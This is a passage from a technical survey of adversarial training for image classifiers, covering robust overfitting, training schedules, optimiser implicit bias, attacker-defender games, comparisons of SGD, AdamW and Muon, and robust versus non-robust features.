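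Researchers have proposed several other causes of robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to the memorisation of non-robust examples and to sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. It adds that early stopping and weight averaging have only partly solved the problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* lists noisy labels as another proposed cause, and reports that robust overfitting is less pronounced at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger ones. Noisy labels could explain this difference if larger perturbations sometimes change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues found such cases in the test set at 8/255, and a network trained on similar images can only memorise them.

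### How much more data helps

Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images (masking out a patch and blending pairs of images). None of these gave more than 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training, compared with 53.1% with early stopping alone.

With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy no longer declined steadily, but it fluctuated by about 4 points over the last five epochs, around an average of 52.9%. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about 0.5 points, so the network itself must have been changing between epochs, and the stopping point still mattered.

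*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training with synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step, eliminates robust overfitting. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack after 400 epochs with 1 million synthetic images, and 67.31% after 2,400 epochs with 20 million.

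Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, most of them synthetic. In the 2,400-epoch run, the network saw each synthetic image only about five times on average, whereas in a 200-epoch run on the original data alone, it would see every photograph 200 times. The comparison is imperfect because the longer run also used larger batches and both runs used weight averaging. But Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this recipe arguably the most effective remedy so far in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The harm from training too long therefore seems to depend heavily on how often the network sees the same images.

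### Starting with clean images

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, asked whether the early epochs need adversarial examples. They took a fully trained robust network and tested it on adversarial examples made with its weights from earlier epochs. It classified those from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images. They concluded that such early examples contribute little to the final network, so they trained on clean images up to a chosen point and then switched to adversarial examples.

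The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD.

| Network | Standard | Delayed | Standard, stopped early | Delayed, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 41.1% |

For the WideResNet, delaying adversarial training cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8, and early stopping cut it to 4.1. Judging by the reported times, the switch came at around epoch 85 and both early-stopped runs ended near epoch 115. The delayed run therefore had about 30 adversarial epochs, compared with 115 in the standard run, but was 4.4 points more robust.

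The delay looks less valuable for the smaller networks. It raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 3.4 points without early stopping but by only 0.5 points with it, which suggests that the delay and early stopping mainly reduce the same overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the delay made no difference to robust accuracy for either network tested.

Gupta and colleagues used PGD with up to 100 steps and adversarial examples from separately trained networks, but not AutoAttack. The examples from other networks were less effective than white-box PGD, so there was no obvious gradient masking.

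### When the switch comes too late

Gupta and colleagues found that clean and robust accuracy were both lower when training switched to adversarial examples after the learning rate had dropped. They think the smaller weight updates kept the network from adapting to the new examples. They recommend switching once clean accuracy levels off but before the learning rate first drops.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, recommend a later switch from clean to adversarial images, between epochs 110 and 140 of a 200-epoch run. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that describes how a weight update for one image changes the network's output on another. The kernel changed rapidly for about ten epochs, then hardly at all until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and then rapidly again. Different training methods produced similar kernels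 early in training and very different ones after the drop, which suggested that clean images could replace adversarial ones in the early stage.

They tested the idea on a ResNet-18 using TE, a variant of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting.

| Switch at epoch | Learning rate after the switch | Adversarial epochs | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.1 | 200 | 55.2% | 50.5% | 5.0 |
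| 90 | 0.1 | 110 | 54.7% | 49.4% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 54.2% | 49.0% | 3.2 |
| 110 | 0.01 | 90 | 54.2% | 49.1% | 3.0 |
| 140 | 0.01 | 60 | 52.8% | 47.2% | 2.5 |
| 150 | 0.001 | 50 | 49.4% | 43.6% | 2.3 |
| 160 | 0.001 | 40 | 49.6% | 43.2% | 2.1 |

Delaying the switch to adversarial training from epoch 140 to 150 lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points, but delaying it another ten epochs lowers it by only 0.4. Each delay removes ten adversarial epochs, so the number of epochs removed can't explain the difference. The learning rate drops from 0.01 to 0.001 at epoch 150, so a network that switches at 140 gets ten epochs of adversarial training at the higher rate, while one that switches at 150 gets none.

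This may partly reconcile the two recommendations. In the WideResNet runs of Gupta and colleagues, the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and again at 105, so a late switch left almost no time at the intermediate rate. But their ResNets stayed at that rate until epoch 150, and Gupta and colleagues report similar curves for those networks. The shorter run, 155 epochs instead of 200, could also have contributed.

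Even the recommended window lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 3.3 points, well above the usual variation between seeds. The loss under PGD is smaller, at 0.9 to 2.4 points, so the PGD results of Gupta and colleagues may also understate the loss from a delay.

### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Another option is to start training with weak attacks instead of none. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. Replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust. They inferred that strong attacks are unnecessary early in training and may even be harmful, but help later.

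They then designed a gradual schedule based on FOSC, which they introduced in this paper to measure how close an attack has come to its best result. At epoch t, PGD stops changing an image once its FOSC is no higher than

c_t = max( c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0 ).

The paper sets c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, so the threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 by epoch 50 and is zero for the last 20 epochs. A rough attack is therefore enough early in training, but nearly every image gets the full ten steps by the end.

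On a WideResNet, the schedule gave 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But under C&W, an attack that uses a different loss, the gain was only 0.5 points. An older schedule that increased the number of PGD steps over time did slightly better than the baseline under PGD but 4.5 points worse under C&W. Gains under PGD alone are therefore weak evidence that this kind of schedule improves robustness.

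The baseline is also low compared with the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues got on a similar network using plain PGD training with early stopping. An easy start may therefore help largely by reducing overfitting. In the TE experiments, where overfitting was already under control, every delay reduced robustness.

### Fine-tuning a finished network

Jeddi and colleagues took a WideResNet-28-10 that had finished ordinary training and trained it on PGD examples for only ten epochs. Their learning rate schedule starts low, rises for a few epochs and then falls quickly, which gives the network a chance to adapt. This may explain the apparent conflict with the poor results of late switching, since they did not continue at the low learning rate where ordinary training had ended.

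The fine-tuned network had 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The comparison network, a slightly different WideResNet with full adversarial training, had 87.3% and 45.8%. Fine-tuning took 486 minutes, compared with 5,418 for full adversarial training. The 486 minutes seem to exclude the ordinary training, which took 780 minutes for a similar network. Even with that added, the total would be less than a quarter of the time for full adversarial training.

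It is doubtful that fine-tuning gives better robustness. The 51.7% is 6 points below what Rice and colleagues achieved with the same architecture and early stopping. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture and found 23.3% robust accuracy with fine-tuning against 20.5% with full adversarial training, but they again did not mention early stopping for the baseline.

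The attack was also too weak for a reliable comparison. Jeddi and colleagues used only 20-step PGD, reasoning that a network that resists PGD will also resist other attacks. But Mądry and colleagues conjectured this only for gradient-based attacks, and AutoAttack usually gives lower figures than PGD. The fine-tuned network's true robustness is probably below 51.7%, and a stronger attack could have reduced it by more or less than the baseline's.

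### What pretraining leaves behind

Pretraining on more images improved robust accuracy. When Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the clean training stage, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a ResNet-50 pretrained in the usual way reached 43.0% after adversarial fine-tuning, slightly below the 45.0% from full adversarial training. The same architecture pretrained on around a billion images reached 50.5%. The extra images appeared only in the clean stage, so something the network learned there must have persisted through the adversarial stage and improved its robustness.

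The type of pretraining also matters. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks pretrained to reconstruct missing pixels were less robust after adversarial training than networks pretrained to classify images. The suggested reason is that reconstruction makes a network rely more on fine detail, which small perturbations can easily change. Huang and colleagues' own adversarial training on ImageNet starts from strong pretrained networks.

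These results contrast with the kernel experiments, where clean and adversarial images were nearly interchangeable in the early epochs. If the pretraining data or task is different enough, its influence can last through adversarial training.

### Learning one attack after another

A developer may also need to defend an existing model against a new type of attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then on three other attacks in turn for ten epochs each. These included StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, and ReColor, which alters the colours.

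In the table, the figure before each slash is for plain training on the newest attack, and the figure after it is for the same training with an added penalty. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all four attacks on it.

| Newest attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 / 69.8 | 2.1 / 48.2 | 28.4 / 34.0 | 44.9 / 65.5 | 1.2 / 31.3 |
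| StAdv | 45.5 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.1 / 21.4 | 42.0 / 70.9 | 5.9 / 21.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 47.3 | 41.6 / 42.1 | 63.5 / 68.6 | 7.7 / 36.6 |
| ReColor | 66.5 / 61.6 | 3.9 / 25.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 69.0 / 69.3 | 2.5 / 19.2 |

Ten epochs of training on StAdv removed 24 points of the ℓ2 robustness that 100 epochs had built up. Ten epochs on ℓ∞ attacks then restored it but removed most of the robustness to StAdv. How much earlier robustness the network loses evidently depends on how similar the new attack is to the old ones.

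The penalty is the average over training images of

max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h(x) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. It resembles the second term of TRADES, with ordinary distance in place of KL divergence. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term for sampling error. Keeping the scores stable should therefore protect against attacks that are absent from the current stage. With the penalty, the loss of ℓ2 robustness after StAdv training shrank from 24 points to about 8.

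The penalty doesn't prevent forgetting over a longer sequence, as the last row shows. Mixing old attacks back into training helps more. When each batch used one of the known attacks, favoring those that caused the most errors at that point, accuracy against all four ended at 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

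The timing of a penalty can matter too. Dai and colleagues tried a version that takes less compute and measures how much random noise, rather than an attack, changes the scores. Using it in the initial training improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but using it during fine-tuning reduced combined robustness for many pairs of old and new attacks.

### Order or amount?

None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of order, which would require using the same images, attacks and computation in two different sequences. Stopping earlier means less training, and synthetic images and larger pretraining sets add data. Delayed training and fine-tuning both move adversarial epochs to the end and reduce their number. The schedule of Wang, Ma and colleagues also reduces the total number of attack steps, and they did not test it in reverse.

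The best evidence for an order effect comes from training on several attacks. Dai and colleagues trained a network from scratch with one of four attacks chosen at random for each batch, and it classified 30.8% of images correctly under all four. With plain training on the same attacks one after another, the figure was 2.5%. The sequential run spent far more time on ℓ2 than on the other attacks, but its network had learned to resist StAdv reasonably well before the later stages undid this.

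The sharp drop between switching at epoch 140 and at epoch 150 is evidence of a narrower timing effect, that adversarial examples need to enter training while the learning rate is high enough for the network to change. A direct test would use 60 consecutive adversarial epochs at the start, middle or end of a 200-epoch run, with clean images in the remaining epochs and the same learning-rate schedule each time. If adversarial training produces only the "shallow patches" that Hebbar and Hubinger describe, a network that gets its adversarial epochs at the start should have almost no robustness by the end.

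## Is there one robust solution, and does the optimiser decide which is reached?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data equally well. The optimiser partly determines which of them a training run reaches, because each optimiser tends towards one kind of solution, a tendency known as implicit bias. If the solutions differ in robustness, changing the optimiser could make a network more or less robust without changing its final training loss. For linear classifiers, researchers have proved which solution each optimiser reaches and which attacks that solution resists best.

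### Distance to the boundary

A linear classifier predicts one of two classes from the sign of its score, a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose an input's score for the correct class is s. The attacker has to push s down to zero, and how far a budget of ε can push it depends on the threat model:

- An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by ε. This lowers the score by ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights.
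- An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving straight towards the boundary, which lowers the score by ε times ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights.
- An ℓ1 attacker has a total of ε to divide among the values. It does best to spend everything on the value with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε times ‖w‖∞, the size of that weight.

The distance from the input to the boundary is therefore s divided by a norm of the weights, called the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Among the classifiers that give every training point a score of at least 1, the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁ resists the largest ℓ∞ attacks on those points, and the one with the smallest ‖w‖₂ resists the largest ℓ2 attacks. If an optimiser tends to find solutions where one of these norms is small, that tendency determines which type of attack the classifier resists.

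### Three optimisers on two points

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ has two training points, (2, 1) in the positive class and (−2, −1) in the negative class. Both points have a score of 2w₁ + w₂ for their correct class. The loss, exp(−score), never reaches zero, so training increases the weights without limit. Only the direction of the weights affects the predictions, so we can scale them to make the score 1.

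The three optimisers below are all forms of steepest descent. Each looks for the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, but they measure size differently. In this example, raising w₁ always helps twice as much as raising w₂. Starting from zero weights:

- Gradient descent raises w₁ twice as fast as w₂ and ends up in the direction (0.4, 0.2).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always w₁, and ends up at (0.5, 0).
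- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, like FGSM applied to weights instead of pixels, and ends up at (1/3, 1/3).

The table gives the radius of each solution, meaning the largest attack that both points withstand.

| Optimiser | Weights | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
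| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

A different classifier is the most robust to each attack. All three classify both clean points correctly, but under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1.8, the one trained with coordinate descent still gets both right and the other two get both wrong.

### The general result for ordinary training

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, showed that this pattern is general. They combined a result from robust optimisation, that the most robust linear classifier has the smallest dual norm, with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about which classifier steepest descent converges to. It follows that training without adversarial examples tends towards the linear classifier that best resists ℓ∞ attacks under coordinate descent, ℓ2 attacks under gradient descent and ℓ1 attacks under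 sign descent.

The theorem assumes that some linear classifier gets every training point right, that the loss is exponential, that the steps are not too large and that training never stops. It holds for any starting weights, so in this setting the random seed does not affect the final radius, although the choice of optimiser can change it a lot.

The influence of the starting weights can take a very long time to fade, though. Suppose gradient descent starts from (0, 1) in the two-point example, with the loss summed over both points and a learning rate of 0.01. After about 4,000 steps the weights are (2, 2), with an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5. After about 600,000 steps they are (4, 3), with a radius of 1.57, still short of the eventual 1.67. Progress slows because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score rises. A run that stops after a realistic number of steps may therefore still depend on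 its seed.

Faghri and colleagues tested the predictions on random data with 100 values per input, using three seeds and tuning each method's settings. Each optimiser found the classifier most robust to its own attack. The optimisers differed more with fewer training points, which makes sense because fewer points leave more classifiers to choose from.

They also showed that a very small penalty on the right norm of the weights leads to the same solution. If the penalised problem has only one solution, the outcome depends on the penalty rather than the optimiser. A developer who knows which norm matters could therefore make the preference explicit in the penalty and use any convenient optimiser.

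### The same optimiser with a different architecture

The way a model represents its weights can matter as much as the optimiser. Faghri and colleagues considered a two-layer linear network whose first layer slides a set of weights along the input, as a convolutional network does. This network can only compute weighted sums, like the plain linear classifier, but gradient descent leads it to a different solution, the one that best resists perturbations whose size is limited at each frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail.

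Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, u² − v², and trained u and v by gradient descent. Each parameter's gradient is then proportional to its current size, so weights that are already large grow fastest. In the two-point example, w₁ would outgrow w₂ until the direction was close to (1, 0), the solution that coordinate descent finds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this kind of model tends towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest ‖w‖₁. They expect this solution to be the true minimum but have not proved it.

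### What adversarial training changes

Tsilivis and colleagues then extended the theorem to adversarial training. Their result again covers linear classifiers with an exponential loss and any starting weights, but it assumes infinitely small steps and data that some linear classifier can separate even under attack. Each optimiser still tends towards the smallest weights in its own norm, but now every training point must have a score of at least 1 after the worst attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, this means

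score on the clean point − ε · ‖w‖₁ ≥ 1.

In the two-point example, the score after the worst attack is (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂ if neither weight is negative. With a training budget of ε = 0.5, this is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, so gradient descent favours w₁ by three to one instead of two to one. With a budget above 1, the attacker can reverse the sign of the second value, so any positive weight on it lowers the score.

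| Training budget | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figures are ℓ∞ radii. At a budget of 1.5, all three optimisers reach the same classifier, (1, 0). At 0.5, the classifier still depends on the choice of optimiser. Sign descent's classifier withstands the attack used in training, so training gives it no incentive to reach a larger radius.

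Tsilivis and colleagues show that adversarial training acts like a penalty on the classifier's weights, measured in the dual of the attack's norm, and that the penalty gets heavier as the attack budget grows. At the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand, all the classifiers that withstand it have the same margin. They conclude that all the optimisers then reach the same solution, though strictly this requires that only one such classifier exists.

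### Robustness on new data

The radii above concern the training points, but in practice a classifier needs to resist attacks on new data. For ℓ∞ attacks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that how well it does so depends on how many input values the true rule uses. Their upper bound on the error contains a term for the attack. If the true rule gives k of the d input values a weight of about 1 and ignores the rest, this term is proportional to εk for the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖₁ and to ε√(kd) for the one with the smallest ‖w‖₂. With d = 512 and k = 4, that is 4ε against about 45ε. If the rule uses all 512 values, the two terms are equal.

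A small ‖w‖₁ isn't always better, even against ℓ∞ attacks. When the true rule uses most of the features but each input has only a few nonzero ones, another part of the bound favours gradient descent. In simulations on such data, gradient descent sometimes matched or beat coordinate descent.

In simulations where the rule and the inputs both used all 512 values, the optimisers did about equally well in ordinary training. The bounds predicted little difference in adversarial training too, but with few training examples, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for one optimiser than for another. To compare solutions close to the theoretical limit, Tsilivis and colleagues raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which avoids much of the slowdown in the two-point example.

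On average, coordinate descent's advantage over gradient descent grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the largest feasible budget. Beyond some point the advantage shrank again, as we would expect if the solutions were converging. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter more with a moderate budget than in ordinary training.

### What fails to carry over to deep networks

The proofs rely on a given perturbation changing a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every input. In a deep network, the effect depends on the image and can change as the perturbation grows. Faghri and colleagues show that a version of their argument still holds if the network is linear within the perturbation budget around every training image. The distance to the boundary is then the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The argument fails when the score curves sharply, and gradient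 masking is an extreme case of this.

A deep network may also have no single solution for the optimiser to approach. For some networks, gradient descent provably tends towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest total weight. There can be several such points, and different seeds could lead to different ones. There is no comparable theorem for sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues expect something similar to hold, but they call this a leap of faith.

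Experiments with small networks tested whether the optimiser still matters. One used networks with a single hidden layer, trained on a small set of handwritten 2s and 7s, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Without attacks, gradient descent and sign descent did about equally well. With adversarial training, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on the test images, averaged over three seeds. Only gradient descent showed robust overfitting.

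The two-point example suggests the opposite, since sign descent was the worst of the three there against ℓ∞ attacks. The order reversed in convolutional networks, where gradient descent was more robust. The difference was largest with few training images and large budgets. So the optimiser affects the robustness of these networks, but the linear theory doesn't predict which optimiser will give more robustness.

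These experiments used only three seeds, which is few for such small training sets, and each seed changed the training images as well as the initial weights. The convolutional networks also used very different learning rates (0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent), because sign descent diverged at the higher rates that Tsilivis and colleagues tried. Part of the difference between the two methods' results could come from step size.

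In their tests on deep networks, Faghri and colleagues compared published defences rather than optimisers. They found another difference from linear models, where the smallest weight penalties gave the most robust classifiers. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, robustness fell as the penalty shrank. They suspect that larger networks and longer training might remove this difference.

### When attack and defence never settle

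In the cases so far, the attack was updated as the weights changed. If training instead refits the weights completely before each update to the attack, it may never reach a solution. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models adversarial training as a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker picks the worst perturbation for the current classifier, then the defender picks the best classifier for the perturbed data.

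The two-point example shows what can go wrong with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5. We only need to consider the point (2, 1), because the other point mirrors it.

1. The classifier has positive weights on both values. The attacker lowers both by 1.5, which turns the point into (0.5, −0.5).
2. The defender refits the classifier to the attacked point. The second value now indicates the wrong class, so it gets a negative weight. The new weights have the direction (1, −1).
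3. The attacker now lowers the first value and raises the second, which gives (0.5, 2.5).
4. The defender refits again and gets weights in the direction (1, 5). Both are positive, so the game returns to step 1.

The classifier alternates between two versions with ℓ∞ radii of 0.5 and 1.17, so neither withstands the budget of 1.5. The weights (1, 0) would withstand it, with a radius of 2. The second value causes this failure because it is a non-robust feature. An attacker can reverse its average, and refitting always gives weight to the reversed version.

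Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on any non-robust feature either changes sign or becomes zero from one round to the next. They assumed that the two classes' averages are negatives of each other and that the features are independent within each class. The defender minimises the hinge loss, which is zero once the score reaches 1, plus a penalty on the squared weights. To prove that the weights as a whole never converge, they also needed many non-robust features, an attack budget more than twice each such feature's average, and a strong enough penalty.

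The same game has a Nash equilibrium, a stable solution where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the example, the attacker lowers the second value by exactly 1, to zero, although the budget allows 1.5. The second value then gives no information about the class, so the defender's best weights are in the direction (1, 0). Against those weights, the attacker gains nothing by changing the second value further. Balcan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in their game, that it gives no weight to non-robust features, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, but taking turns may not find this robust solution.

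### How real training differs from taking turns

Balcan and colleagues compared this procedure with a method that puts the formula for the worst attack into the loss, so that the attack changes whenever the weights do. They used artificial data with one strong feature, which indicated the right class 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averaged 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average of all 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so together they identify the class almost perfectly. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01, making them all indicate the wrong class.

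Taking turns gave a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method gave one with 70% on both measures, as we would expect from a classifier that relies on the strong feature alone.

On handwritten 0s and 1s, with a budget of 64/255, the direct method reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for taking turns. Here the defender took five gradient steps in each round instead of refitting completely, and the gap depended on the number of steps. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of taking turns by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20.

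Adversarial training of deep networks normally generates new adversarial examples for every weight update, as in the one-step case. The cycle is therefore a poor description of standard training, but it suggests a risk in reusing adversarial examples for many weight updates. It also shows that solving each half of the problem more exactly can make the overall result worse. The direct method isn't available for deep networks because they have no simple formula for the worst attack.

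### SGD, AdamW and Muon

Most adversarial training of image classifiers uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch and usually adds momentum. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD with two newer optimisers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and adjusts it to change the layer about equally in every direction. Without momentum, Muon would also be a form of steepest descent, with step size measured by how much the update can stretch a vector.

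They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Two were vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and process them together. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint, chosen on a small set of held-out images, followed by that of the final checkpoint.

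| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% / 41.7% | 39.6% / 38.6% | 43.9% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% / 37.2% | 42.5% / 41.4% | 46.7% / 43.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% / 39.2% | 42.6% / 40.9% | 46.6% / 46.8% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% / 26.2% | 12.1% / 12.9% | 30.4% / 19.9% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% / 25.6% | 12.9% / 6.1% | 31.8% / 23.0% |

Which optimiser gives the more robust model can depend on whether training stops at the best checkpoint or runs to the end. On the PreActResNet-18, SGD has the best checkpoint by 1.9 points, but Muon finishes 2 points ahead because it loses almost no robustness late in training. On the WideResNet-34-10, SGD beats AdamW at the best checkpoint but finishes 4 points behind it. Muon also learns faster. In one comparison on the PreActResNet-18, its accuracy against several kinds of attack combined had reached 40% to 44% by epochs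 10 to 15, when SGD's was 25% to 35%, though SGD later caught up.

Muon leads on both WideResNets whichever checkpoint is used, while SGD leads on both transformers. AdamW barely trained the transformers when the attack was ℓ∞, reaching a clean accuracy of only 17% to 18%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the best checkpoints had a robust accuracy of 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. The final checkpoints had 8.4% with SGD, 9.3% with Muon and 7.3% with AdamW. Muon's final lead is no larger than the sampling error, but SGD's best checkpoint was clearly better than its last.

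### Was the comparison fair?

The paper reports no repeated seeds and no error bars. A difference of two points would be large for standard adversarial training with SGD, where the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.2 points. But single runs can't show whether AdamW and Muon are as consistent as SGD, and AdamW's failures on the transformers suggest that at least some of its settings were close to unstable.

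Tuning is a bigger problem, because the paper describes no systematic tuning of each optimiser for CIFAR-10. It gives a starting learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for transformers, with a lower one to stabilise AdamW. Optimisers scale their steps differently, so the same learning rate affects each one differently. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues used 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for the other two, and they say Muon needs more tuning there before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

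The SGD results also look weak next to earlier ones. Under 100 steps of PGD, the best PreActResNet-18 checkpoint with SGD had 48.1% robust accuracy, while Wu and colleagues averaged 52.6% with a similar ResNet-18. Under the same attack, the WideResNet-34-10 had 46.5% with SGD and 49.4% with Muon. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with a smaller WideResNet, using SGD and early stopping, although they used 20 PGD steps instead of 100. The extra steps usually lower robust accuracy by only a point or two, so better settings for SGD could plausibly have raised it more than the switch to Muon did. One possible cause of the weak SGD results is the learning rate of 1.0, ten times the 0.1 that Gonçalves and colleagues used.

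Another table in the paper gives AutoAttack results for the WideResNet-34-10, but they match the APGD results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. AutoAttack normally finds at least a few more errors than APGD, so these figures add no independent evidence.

Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for solutions that tolerate small weight changes by computing each update at slightly altered weights, chosen to raise the loss. On the WideResNet-34-10, SAM's robust accuracy was 46.1% at its best checkpoint and 46.2% at its final one, so the stopping point hardly mattered. Muon's best was slightly higher, at 46.7%, but it fell to 43.8% by the end of training. On the ViT-B, SAM peaked lower than Muon (28.1% against 30.4%) but finished 8.6 points higher.

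### Does the optimiser choose which attack to resist?

To explain Muon's results, Yan and colleagues proved that Muon, combined with a penalty that shrinks the weights, limits how much each layer can amplify its input. At their settings the limit was about 2,200, but the largest values they measured were between about 1 and 55 for all three optimisers. These are so far below the limit that it can't explain the differences in robustness. The layers of the AdamW network also amplified some directions far more than others, with a ratio of about 50 compared with about 5 for SGD and Muon. AdamW was the least robust of the three on that network, but this is only a correlation.

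The linear theory predicts, more specifically, that each optimiser favours resistance to a particular kind of attack. Yan and colleagues also tested the networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12, which allows a rough check of this prediction.

| Network (best checkpoint) | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 8.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
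| WideResNet-34-20 | 8.3% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B | 32.6% | 4.5% | 28.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.0% | 10.4% | 28.7% |

On the two WideResNets, Muon was better than SGD against ℓ∞ attacks and worse against ℓ1 attacks, the kind of trade-off the theory describes. On the PreActResNet-18, Muon was worse against ℓ∞ attacks and better against ℓ1 attacks, and on the transformers SGD was better against both. The architecture had a much larger effect than the choice between SGD and Muon. With SGD, the ViT-B was about 15 points less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the PreActResNet-18 but about 25 points more robust to ℓ1 attacks, which neither network had trained on.

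## Do separately trained robust networks learn the same features and fail on the same inputs?

Adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random seed usually have almost the same robust accuracy, but they could still rely on different patterns and fail on different images. They should share many weaknesses if adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data, but have separate ones if each example exploits an accident of one training run.

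### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the second explanation. In their terms, a feature is any number f(x) that a network could compute from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

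average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

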